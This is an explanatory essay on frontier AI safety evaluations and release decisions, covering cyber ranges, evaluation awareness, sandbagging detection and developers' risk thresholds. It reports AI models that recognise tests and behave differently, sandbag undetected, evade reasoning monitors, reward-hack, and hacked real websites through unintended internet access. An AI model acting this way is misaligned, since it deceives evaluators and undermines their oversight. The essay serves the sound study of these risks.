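The most widely shared fault is probably testing an early version of the model, since tests in every domain may use it. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The earlier version solved it in three of ten attempts and the later one in six of ten, a difference that chance alone could explain. But the later version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had solved that network before. Tests in several domains could also fail together if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

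Evaluators can't remove these faults completely, because there is always some way to get more out of a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers putting more effort into elicitation than an attacker would, but calls this probably too conservative and leaves open how much is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of matching its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The review scores the policy 75% on this point and asks the developer to state what resources it assumes.

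Evaluators can look for signs of a fault that affects several tests. If scores are still rising when the model reaches its token limit, they are lower bounds on what it can do. Evaluators can also run an older model with well-known abilities through the same setup. If it scores lower than it used to, the setup is at fault. This check can't reveal that the tests were run on an early version of the new model, so the developer has to repeat some of them on the version it intends to release.

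### Harms that need several skills

Tests can also be accurate one by one and still miss a danger. Suppose, in another invented example, that an attack has four stages, each with its own test and its own threshold of 80% success. A model scores 70% on every test, so it is below every threshold. If it gets only one try at each stage, it completes the attack 0.7⁴ of the time, or 24%. If it can try each stage three times, it gets through a stage with probability

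1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%

and completes all four stages about 90% of the time.

Separate tests can also overstate what a model can do. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at each of ten stages is above every threshold, but with one try at each stage it completes the whole task only 35% of the time. Doing better than that depends on noticing failures and recovering from them, which a test of one stage doesn't measure.

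Separate tests are enough if a harm requires a skill the model clearly lacks, but not if its other skills can make up for the missing one. They also fail if the thresholds were set on the assumption that a human attacker will supply the other skills. A biology threshold, for example, might be set for a user who can write software and plan a project. A model that falls slightly short of that threshold but can also do the coding and planning could help an unskilled person more than a model that only crosses the threshold.

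Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten skills make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a similar point about AI agents with several tools. They assume that an agent with T tools has at least

T + αT(T − 1)/2

separate aspects of quality to check, where α is the share of pairs of tools that interact. With α = 0.2, that is 19 aspects for ten tools and 58 for twenty. The formula is an assumption in their argument, which is about cheating rather than dangerous skills, but it shows why checks on each part fall behind.

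An end-to-end test makes the model carry out the whole task, so evaluators don't have to list the combinations. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps, from first exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI built it because even its expert-level hacking challenges "only test specific skills in isolation", as it writes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

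Mythos Preview solved 73% of those expert challenges. If every step of The Last Ones were that hard and the model had one try at each, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. The earlier version finished in three of ten attempts. Many of the steps must be easier than an expert challenge, or the model must recover from many of its mistakes. Nobody could have worked out the 30% completion rate from the 73% score on expert challenges.

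The same arithmetic explains why end-to-end scores can jump. With one try at each of 32 steps, these are the chances of finishing:

| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

A small gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes a task into one that usually does. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five of the six benchmarks they analysed. Greater reliability may partly explain why models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it.

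Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting finished attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones before any model had finished it, and Mythos Preview averaged 22. The token limit also matters, since no model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

A model may fail an end-to-end test for reasons that have little to do with the skill the evaluator wants to measure. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before it. Its failure was therefore weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial systems. Starting some runs partway through the attack would help, and AISI plans to start runs of the next Zero Energy both outside and inside the network.

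Both of these earlier networks are also easier to attack than real ones. AISI points out that they have no active defenders and that the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks.

Zero Energy answers part of this objection. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the test has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to discover their own. AISI saw them do original security research in the process. Mathur puts the median cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

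But the tests still had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for what the models can do from inside a network, but the tests don't show that the models could have broken in from outside.

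Other groups are building similar tests. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes an open set of simulated networks on which leading AI systems already complete a fair share of realistic attacks. These tests all combine skills within cybersecurity, so a harm that combined hacking with biology or manipulation would need a different test. To cover the biology, evaluators would have to link substitute tasks in one continuous session, such as having the model plan an experiment, order harmless materials and interpret the results.

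### Margins, shared warnings and follow-up tests

A developer can allow for late warnings and low scores by acting before a model reaches a threshold. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers applies this idea by requiring signatories to sort risks into tiers with safety margins before they go ahead with a model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

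In the invented example with one safeguards team, a margin of 12 points instead of five would let the team start early enough to have every safeguard ready on time, though the crossings would still be just as close together. The margin has to cover measurement error as well as the time to build safeguards. If weak elicitation makes every score four points too low, the last three safeguards are late again, by up to about two months.

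A margin therefore works only if the developer knows roughly how fast its models improve and how much ability its tests could miss. AISI's comparison of token limits suggests that tests can miss a lot. At 15 points a year, 8 to 13 months of progress is 10 to 16 points, which could use up the whole 12-point margin. With wide margins, developers also build some safeguards long before they need them.

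A developer could also set one warning level for all domains on a general index. When a model reached 155, for example, the developer would test it thoroughly in every domain and start work on all the safeguards. This works well if abilities rise together, and it protects against a weak test in one domain because the warning doesn't depend on that test. But the warning comes too late for a model that is unusually strong in one domain. The model in the earlier table crosses the cybersecurity threshold at a general level of 153, before the shared warning. The developer would therefore need to act on either the general level or the domain's own test, whichever came first. A shared fault that lowers scores on all the benchmarks would delay the general warning too.

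Joint progress also helps evaluators, because a strong result in one domain is a reason to look harder at the others. A developer can therefore respond to one alarm by retesting every domain. In the example with the total shared fault, at least one of the five tests raises an alarm 92% of the time, only slightly better than the 90% for a single test. With the partial fault, at least one raises an alarm more than 99% of the time. The measurements of token limits look more like the partial fault, since the same change added 12 points to some benchmarks and almost nothing to others.

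The follow-up tests need a better setup, because tests with the same scaffold and limits would probably miss the same capabilities again. The developer also has to run them before releasing the model. If a specialist model's result prompts the follow-up tests, those in other domains will mostly find nothing, and the only harm is the money spent on them.

Zero Energy has already prompted a wider response, though only within one domain. AISI expects to test models from other companies. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

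## When the model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It comes from the model, unlike a tight token limit or a weak scaffold, which are faults in the evaluator's setup. A model needs knowledge and reasoning to notice that a scenario is too tidy or that a question resembles a known benchmark, so this ability may improve along with its others. If awareness makes a model perform worse, it can lower scores in every domain at once, as a weak scaffold does, and the error could grow as models become more capable.

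Running an older model through the same setup can expose a bad scaffold, but it helps little when the new model can tell that it is being tested. The older model may not recognise the test, so its normal score is not evidence of how the new model behaves.

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. The change may be innocent, such as taking more care, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. There is a lot of evidence that models recognise tests and some that this changes their behaviour, but very little that they underperform on capability tests unless someone tells them to.

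### How evaluators measure recognition

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Mowshowitz quotes one from Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote that if it hijacked a compiler, "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a broader category, verbalized metagaming, which covers any written reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring. If the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result, OpenAI calls it oversight gaming. The distinction is useful because reasoning about a grader doesn't by itself make a score wrong.

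Counting remarks misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that it measures only metagaming the model puts into words. OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may be recognising fewer of them or writing less about them.

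Another method is to show the model a conversation and ask whether it comes from a test. This produces an answer in every case, and the evaluator can mix in real conversations to check accuracy, since a model that answers "test" for 90% of both tests and real conversations can't tell them apart. But the question itself suggests that the conversation might be a test, so a right answer doesn't show that the model would have considered this unprompted. The model could also answer dishonestly.

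Evaluators with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can check them for signs that the model recognises a test. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from the activations whether a prompt comes from a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tools found that the model suspected a test without writing so. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that awareness spiked in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and coming across unethical information, where a false impression of good behaviour would matter a great deal.

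Probes can mislead too. A probe may respond to the layout of test prompts rather than to anything like a belief about testing, and a model may encode that it is being tested without using that information. Outside evaluators often can't use probes on closed models because they don't have access to the activations.

Rates of evaluation awareness from different testers are hard to compare. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. This doesn't show that Astra is more aware than Mythos Preview, because Mythos Preview's rate comes from different scenarios and probably different methods.

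### Whether more capable models recognise more tests

Recent models from three developers seem more aware that they are being tested. Mythos Preview appeared to show more awareness than Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's November models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Mowshowitz relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and describes awareness in Gemini 4 Argon as "much higher". Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching the company's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, at which a model might evade human oversight without added safeguards.

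These comparisons don't isolate the effect of capability. A newer model was probably also trained on more text about how developers test AI, so awareness of being tested could rise with release date even if general ability had no effect on it.

The effect of size is easier to isolate in open-weight models, because developers often release one family in several sizes. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) covered 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that evaluation awareness rises predictably with size.

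*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested whether evaluation awareness rises with model size according to a power law, in which multiplying size by a given factor always multiplies awareness by the same amount. Awareness did not follow a power law across the 11 models tested, which came from three families. In the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, the best probe's AUC (here, how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones) either fell with size or showed no steady trend.

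The choice of models may explain part of the disagreement, because leaving out a model family that doesn't fit a trend makes the trend look more general than it is. The 2025 study left out Qwen models because their awareness patterns were anomalous, which it linked to earlier reports that the models had seen benchmark questions in training (contamination). The 2026 study kept them, ran two checks for contamination and found no evidence that simple memorisation explained its results.

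Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, suggest that the clues models use to recognize a test change with model size. Among six small open models, the smaller ones reacted to the format of a prompt, while the larger ones often relied on higher-order reasoning. A probe that mostly detects format could therefore miss the reasoning that larger models use. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 probe study, which found that the signal peaked in earlier layers of larger models, since one would expect reasoning about context to appear in later layers. All these models are much weaker than frontier models, so neither a rising trend nor the lack of one is a safe basis for predicting the next release.

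### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Researchers can suppress the internal signal associated with test awareness and see how the model's behavior changes. The blogger akulakov describes Anthropic doing this with Mythos Preview. When Anthropic inhibited the relevant activations, the model cooperated more with misuse and was more often deceptive. The effect was consistent but not dramatic. Interfering with activations can also change behavior for unrelated reasons, so the result is stronger evidence about test awareness if an unrelated change of the same size has no such effect.

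Singh and Chaudhary combined this kind of suppression with removing test-like cues from the prompt. On 200 prompts chosen because they had produced strong awareness of being tested, the combination flipped the models' behaviour 70.58% of the time on average, more often than either step alone. The rate on ordinary tests could be much lower.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. The newsletter onexerxes quotes an analysis in which Gemini models sometimes treated an artificial environment as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which they should play along. In such cases, a test could make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Mowshowitz finds evidence in both directions for Argon.

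Another check is to make the tests more realistic. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72%. OpenAI then built Deployment Simulation, which recreates real conditions of use, and the recognition rate dropped sharply. The company says the method accurately predicted the risk from most attack techniques. The only prediction that was wrong by a factor of ten or more concerned "Calculator Hacking", a form of reward hacking in GPT-5.4. Realism evidently helps, but a single error that large could mislead a developer about a particular danger.

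A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so evaluators can't solve the problem by keeping only the transcripts in which the model doesn't mention one. Anthropic chose the main case studies in one audit this way and warned that this filtering was far from enough.

### Deliberate underperformance

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work showing that frontier models can selectively underperform when instructed to, and other work in which some models did so spontaneously as part of wider scheming. Only the second finding is evidence about whether models would underperform unprompted.

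Sandbagging, or strategically underperforming in evaluations, may be getting harder to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) judged that models at the time would be unlikely to escape even basic monitoring. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade its monitors, so this result too shows that the model can do this, not that it tends to.

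To check a detection method, researchers need models whose true ability they know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team trains some of five models to underperform unless the prompt contains a password. The password restores full performance, which proves that the model has the skill. A blue team then tries to identify which models are underperforming and on which tasks. The other models are decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages, included to test whether a method raises false alarms. A model trained to hide a skill may still differ from one that starts hiding it without such training.

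One way to detect deliberate underperformance comes from clinical psychology, where examiners need to know if a patient is faking an impairment. Someone guessing on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. A score of 16 or less would happen by luck only about once in 50 times, so it suggests that the person knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small language models. When told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method also can't flag a model whose score falls from 80% to 60%, because 60% is still far above chance.

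Another approach is to add random noise to the model's weights. Noise normally lowers performance, so a higher score is a sign of hidden ability. The method requires access to the weights, which most outside evaluators don't have.

### What Anthropic infers from finding nothing

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Its argument about misalignment, meaning conduct that a fully informed person would find clearly objectionable, starts from the claim that these models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and correct it. The report bases its claim on tests in which the models did poorly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and acting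 selectively.

Much of the rest of the argument depends on this claim, because finding no serious misalignment is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden it. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned. If Anthropic's checks would catch 95% of such models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.3%. If misaligned models could hide well enough that the checks caught only 20% of them, a clean result would lower it only to 4%.

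The Risk Report acknowledges this dependence. In section 2.16, Anthropic lists the possibility that it is wrong about the strength of the covert capabilities as a limitation. It also recognises the danger of context-dependent misalignment, which appears only under conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss. In section 2.21, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim is false.

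Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the first claim is probably true for now but objects that the argument for it is partly circular. The evidence comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise those evaluations and hide its skill during them too. Internal readings and unannounced checks during real work would be better evidence because they depend less on the model's cooperation.

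Anthropic also argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its tests of behaviour. Mowshowitz replies that awareness would undermine them much more if the model were dangerously misaligned. He has a point, since a small average effect in models that are mostly well behaved is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a model with a reason to hide its intentions.

He also notes that in Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. A detection rate can therefore be low even if the models hide nothing, so evidence against covert capabilities doesn't by itself justify the 95% in the example.

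### Whether capability tests are less exposed

A common reply is that evaluation awareness threatens tests of behaviour much more than tests of capability. Training rewards both good behaviour and high scores, so a model can look good in a behaviour test by acting as it was trained to, but it has to act against its training to look weak in a capability test.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never in a test it recognises. Its true score on a capability test is 80%, but it gets 40% when it holds back. The first column uses the rates reported for Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.2:

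| Tests recognised | Misbehaviour observed | Score if it holds back in 1 in 20 recognised tests | Score if it always holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 7.1% | 79.4% | 68.4% |
| 41.1% | 5.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% |
| 99.72% | 0.03% | 78.0% | 40.1% |

Capability tests are usually easy to recognise (a list of chemistry questions looks like an exam), so the bottom row is probably the relevant one for them. Making the questions look realistic would help little. The model's tendency to do its best protects the score, and the cheating that METR caught suggests that this tendency is strong, since the cheating was aimed at raising scores.

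A model can also underperform on dangerous tasks without secretly planning to. For example, training it not to help with weapons might also make it give weak answers to biology questions without openly refusing. Mowshowitz thinks people would probably discover deliberate underperformance over time, but that low effort from lack of motivation is harder to detect and already happens to some extent.

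GPT-6.2 Astra's results on OpenAI's High-level biology tests got slightly worse, and thezvi worries that evaluation awareness and sandbagging might be involved. A small drop is weak evidence for that, because newer models often do worse on some tasks and OpenAI had adjusted the model's refusals. The drop also did not change OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High in biology.

Underperformance can only make a model look weaker than it is, so it can't explain OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level in cybersecurity. It could have affected Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, which depended on experts finding the model's help limited. But the experts used a version with no safety training, which should remove one reason for it to underperform.

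Scores in different domains are correlated, which gives evaluators another way to check whether a model is holding back. If a model's biology score is far below what its general capability predicts, the evaluator should find out why before treating the low score as reassuring. This check wouldn't reveal a model that holds back equally in every domain, but such a model would also do worse on ordinary coding and science tests, and its developer would have strong commercial reasons to investigate the drop.

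## How developers turn many results into a release decision

When a developer decides whether to release a model, some of its tests have saturated, others may have missed part of the model's ability, and the results may conflict. A frontier safety framework sets out the questions the developer must answer, but mostly leaves open which results would answer them. When the tests are inconclusive, developers may treat a threshold as crossed because they can't rule it out, compare the model with a stronger one they have already assessed, ask experts or staff, or make a judgement based on all the evidence.

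### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | A model crosses it if | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | Keep filters, access controls and security at least as strong as its ASL-3 protections |
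| Novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | It can stand in for the scarce specialists needed to develop them | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its abilities, its tendencies and how Anthropic monitors it |
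| Automated research and development (R&D) | It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and try to reach unprecedented levels of security |

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic made the commitment conditional in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

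Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models past the automated R&D threshold. The first is when it clearly leads its rivals and can't yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when every rival with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs. Anthropic may choose to pause in other cases, but crossing CB-2 alone doesn't require it to.

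OpenAI assesses cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, using two main levels, High and Critical. It rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind's framework also sets levels by domain, including one for stealth and situational awareness that Gemini 4 Argon may be approaching.

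These lists don't match. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, although the company tests for it. In April 2026, Anthropic made one of its most restrictive release decisions when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's cyber skills. It pointed out that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this.

### Treating a threshold as crossed when tests can't rule it out

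Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. By the model's release in September, OpenAI (2026) was describing it as the company's first to reach the Critical level.

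A simple calculation shows when this kind of caution makes sense. Let p be the chance that a model is past the threshold, H the expected harm if it is and the developer leaves the safeguards off, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, applying them is worthwhile when

pH > C, or p > C/H

If the harm from a crossing would be 50 times the burden of a precaution, the developer should act at any probability of a crossing above 2%, but if the harm would be only twice the burden, the developer should wait until the probability passes 50%. Filters on biology questions are a small burden compared with a catastrophe, so even a small chance of a crossing justifies them. Delaying all development is a much larger burden, which gives a developer a reason to ask for stronger evidence and also a motive to find the evidence weak.

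Anthropic took a middle course when it became hard to rule out that its models had reached a capability threshold. The threshold, which Anthropic has since replaced, was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out this ability with confidence, as it had already noted for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It still concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it published the promised report for that model.

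The policy would have required a similar analysis of misalignment risk for a model past the threshold. Anthropic did this work anyway, which reduced the damage a wrong verdict about the threshold could do but didn't eliminate it, because the policy attached other safeguards to AI research thresholds.

Acting early also weakens the incentive to keep measuring. Anthropic applies CB-1 protections by default to its leading public models, so it has put more effort into tests for CB-2 than into improving its CB-1 tests. In the Claude Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic says it may give less detail on whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards are already in place. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but if the safeguards later fail, the company will know less about how much harm the model could do.

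### Comparing a model with a stronger one

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, seven weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. It argued that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Mythos Preview, which it had already judged to be below CB-2, so Opus 4.8 must be below CB-2 as well. It therefore ran only automated tests of biological risk and skipped the trials with people. These are some of the results:

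| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, end to end | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task, end to end | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.47 | 0.574 |
| RNA task: best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA task: ranking all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA task: ranking the top 5% | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Predicting whether viral shells will assemble, by reasoning only | 0.798 | 0.837 |

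Opus 4.8 also did worse on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. If the models were equally good and the tests independent, Opus 4.8 would do worse on at least seven of the eight untied tests only about 3.5% of the time. The tests aren't fully independent, but the pattern supports Anthropic's claim.

Anthropic had to explain two exceptions. Opus 4.8 ranked the full set of RNA sequences better than Mythos Preview did, but Anthropic judged that this would make little difference to someone trying to optimise a sequence. Opus 4.8 ranked the top 5% no better than chance. Anthropic introduced the top-5% measure in the same system card because it separates recent models better than the old measure. Choosing a measure after seeing the results makes it easier to dismiss an inconvenient result, but the conclusion here doesn't depend on the new measure, since Mythos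 Preview also produced better designs.

The other exception was a test of designing DNA that gets past commercial screening, in which Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic thinks the automatic grader wrongly penalised Mythos Preview's reasonable approach. If so, the scores don't show which model is better at this task. Anthropic doesn't rely on the test for decisions about thresholds.

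A comparison of this kind takes little work and can be strong evidence, but it carries over any mistake in the original assessment. If the experts underestimated Mythos Preview, Anthropic has probably underestimated the danger from Opus 4.8 too. Equally capable models can also pose different risks, because many more people can use a model on general release. Anthropic therefore also considered the risk that a misaligned Opus 4.8 could undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

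The argument is much weaker when the new model is slightly better than the old one. Suppose a threshold lies 10 points above the score of a model that experts have tested thoroughly, and each new release gains 3 points. If the developer compares each release only with the one before, it may conclude every time that little has changed, even though the fourth release is past the threshold. Comparing every release with the model that the experts tested would show the full 12-point gain.

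Mowshowitz sees this danger in Anthropic's case on misalignment, which Anthropic updates by listing what has changed since the last assessment. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged stronger covert capabilities and weaker support for two of its main claims, but kept its conclusion because it considered the remaining support more than sufficient. Mowshowitz agrees for now, but fears that a long series of such updates could keep an argument in use after it has stopped being credible.

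### Expert trials and staff surveys

Developers cannot judge a new frontier model by comparing it with a stronger one, so the decision on CB-2 has depended largely on experts. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but below CB-2. It gave Mythos 5.2 the same rating after running trials in which participants worked on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements.

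By some measures, Mythos 5.2 helped a great deal. Mowshowitz quotes the system card as reporting that 13 of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of the 16 in the other, thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model may have made the work about seven times as fast.

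Other results were much less impressive. No submission had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant.

Anthropic could reasonably give more weight to the second set of results, because CB-2 requires a model to replace a leading specialist from design to deployment, not just save them time. But the estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between two models that received the same verdict. If Anthropic had decided beforehand that feasibility mattered most, and what score would be too high, readers could see how close the next model comes to that score. The participants also had to guess what they could have done alone, so a comparison group working without the model would provide better evidence.

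For AI research, the people best placed to judge a model are often the developer's own staff. Anthropic carried out an 18-person survey on Mythos Preview. A survey that small can miss a substantial minority. If all 18 people in a random sample say that a model can't replace a junior researcher, the share of all staff who disagree could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15%

at the usual 95% level. Staff also have a financial interest in the company, though this could push their answers either way: they may want to praise the model or avoid a finding that slows its release.

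Anthropic supplements such opinions with examples of a model's mistakes. The Opus 4.8 system card describes cases where the model made things up, ignored corrections or skipped easy checks. These examples help explain why staff don't trust a model to work alone, but they don't show how often it fails or whether a human reviewer could easily catch the failures. Mowshowitz thinks the limitations listed for Mythos 5.2 are fairly easy to overcome, so a verdict that depends on them could soon be out of date.

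### Overall judgement and who makes it

Developers must finally weigh evidence that has no common unit. At Anthropic, specialists draft the assessment and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. For a Risk Report, the final decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company. Both bodies must also approve the decision if it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

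A final verdict doesn't show how uncertain the judgement behind it was. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk was low in every category, but said it was less confident about research automation than it had been for any earlier model.

The next Risk Report, published in August 2026, left the rating for automated R&D at "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident in this rating because its best task-based tests had saturated. The rating alone does not show this loss of confidence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

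The same report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. It also changed its assessment of known chemical and biological weapons after Anthropic discovered that some of its filters had been missing for eleven months. Even with accurate tests, the earlier assessment would have been too optimistic, because it assumed that the safeguards were working.

Outsiders can check part of this reasoning. METR (2026) reviewed the research automation section of Anthropic's February report, first as originally written and then with the changes METR expected in the public version. It published both reviews, so readers can see its opinion of the original argument as well as the improved one.

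### One model over three thresholds

GPT-6.2 Astra shows what a decision looks like when several domains are near or past a threshold together. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in two domains. The November assessment of the GPT-6.2 models, which Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter, thezvi, was higher in cybersecurity for both models and higher in self-improvement for one:

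| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

OpenAI reached a separate verdict in each domain instead of combining the results into one number, so a good result in biology can't cancel a bad one in cybersecurity. Separate verdicts also allow safeguards to differ between models. The two GPT-6.2 models came out together, but only Astra requires the safeguards OpenAI uses for a High rating in self-improvement.

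Rating each domain separately doesn't show whether the model's skills are more dangerous together, and it leaves some uncertainty within each domain. Mowshowitz doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology but isn't sure, and he would be more worried if they weren't already Critical in cybersecurity.

That is somewhat reassuring where the protections overlap. Preventing theft of the model, for instance, reduces risk in every domain. But a filter that blocks requests for malware won't block a request for help with a biological virus, so a Critical rating in cybersecurity can't replace a correct rating in biology.

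For self-improvement, the decision to use a model internally may matter more than the decision to release it publicly, because the model can speed up AI research as soon as OpenAI's own researchers start using it. OpenAI was already using both models internally, and it says it strengthened its internal security against human misuse and misaligned behaviour by the models.

The case for releasing a model that has crossed a threshold depends on its safeguards, and some of the evidence about those had become less favourable. OpenAI found that the models had become easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and adjusted what they refuse. In some tests, Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for acknowledging that the self-improvement threshold had been crossed, but doubts that its precautions would be enough if they were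 ever needed.

### How Anthropic rewrote two thresholds

A developer can also change the verdict by changing the threshold. Anthropic revised both CB-2 and the threshold for automated R&D between April and July 2026.

Until May, a model crossed the CB-2 threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Under the new version, a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, meaning the expertise of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

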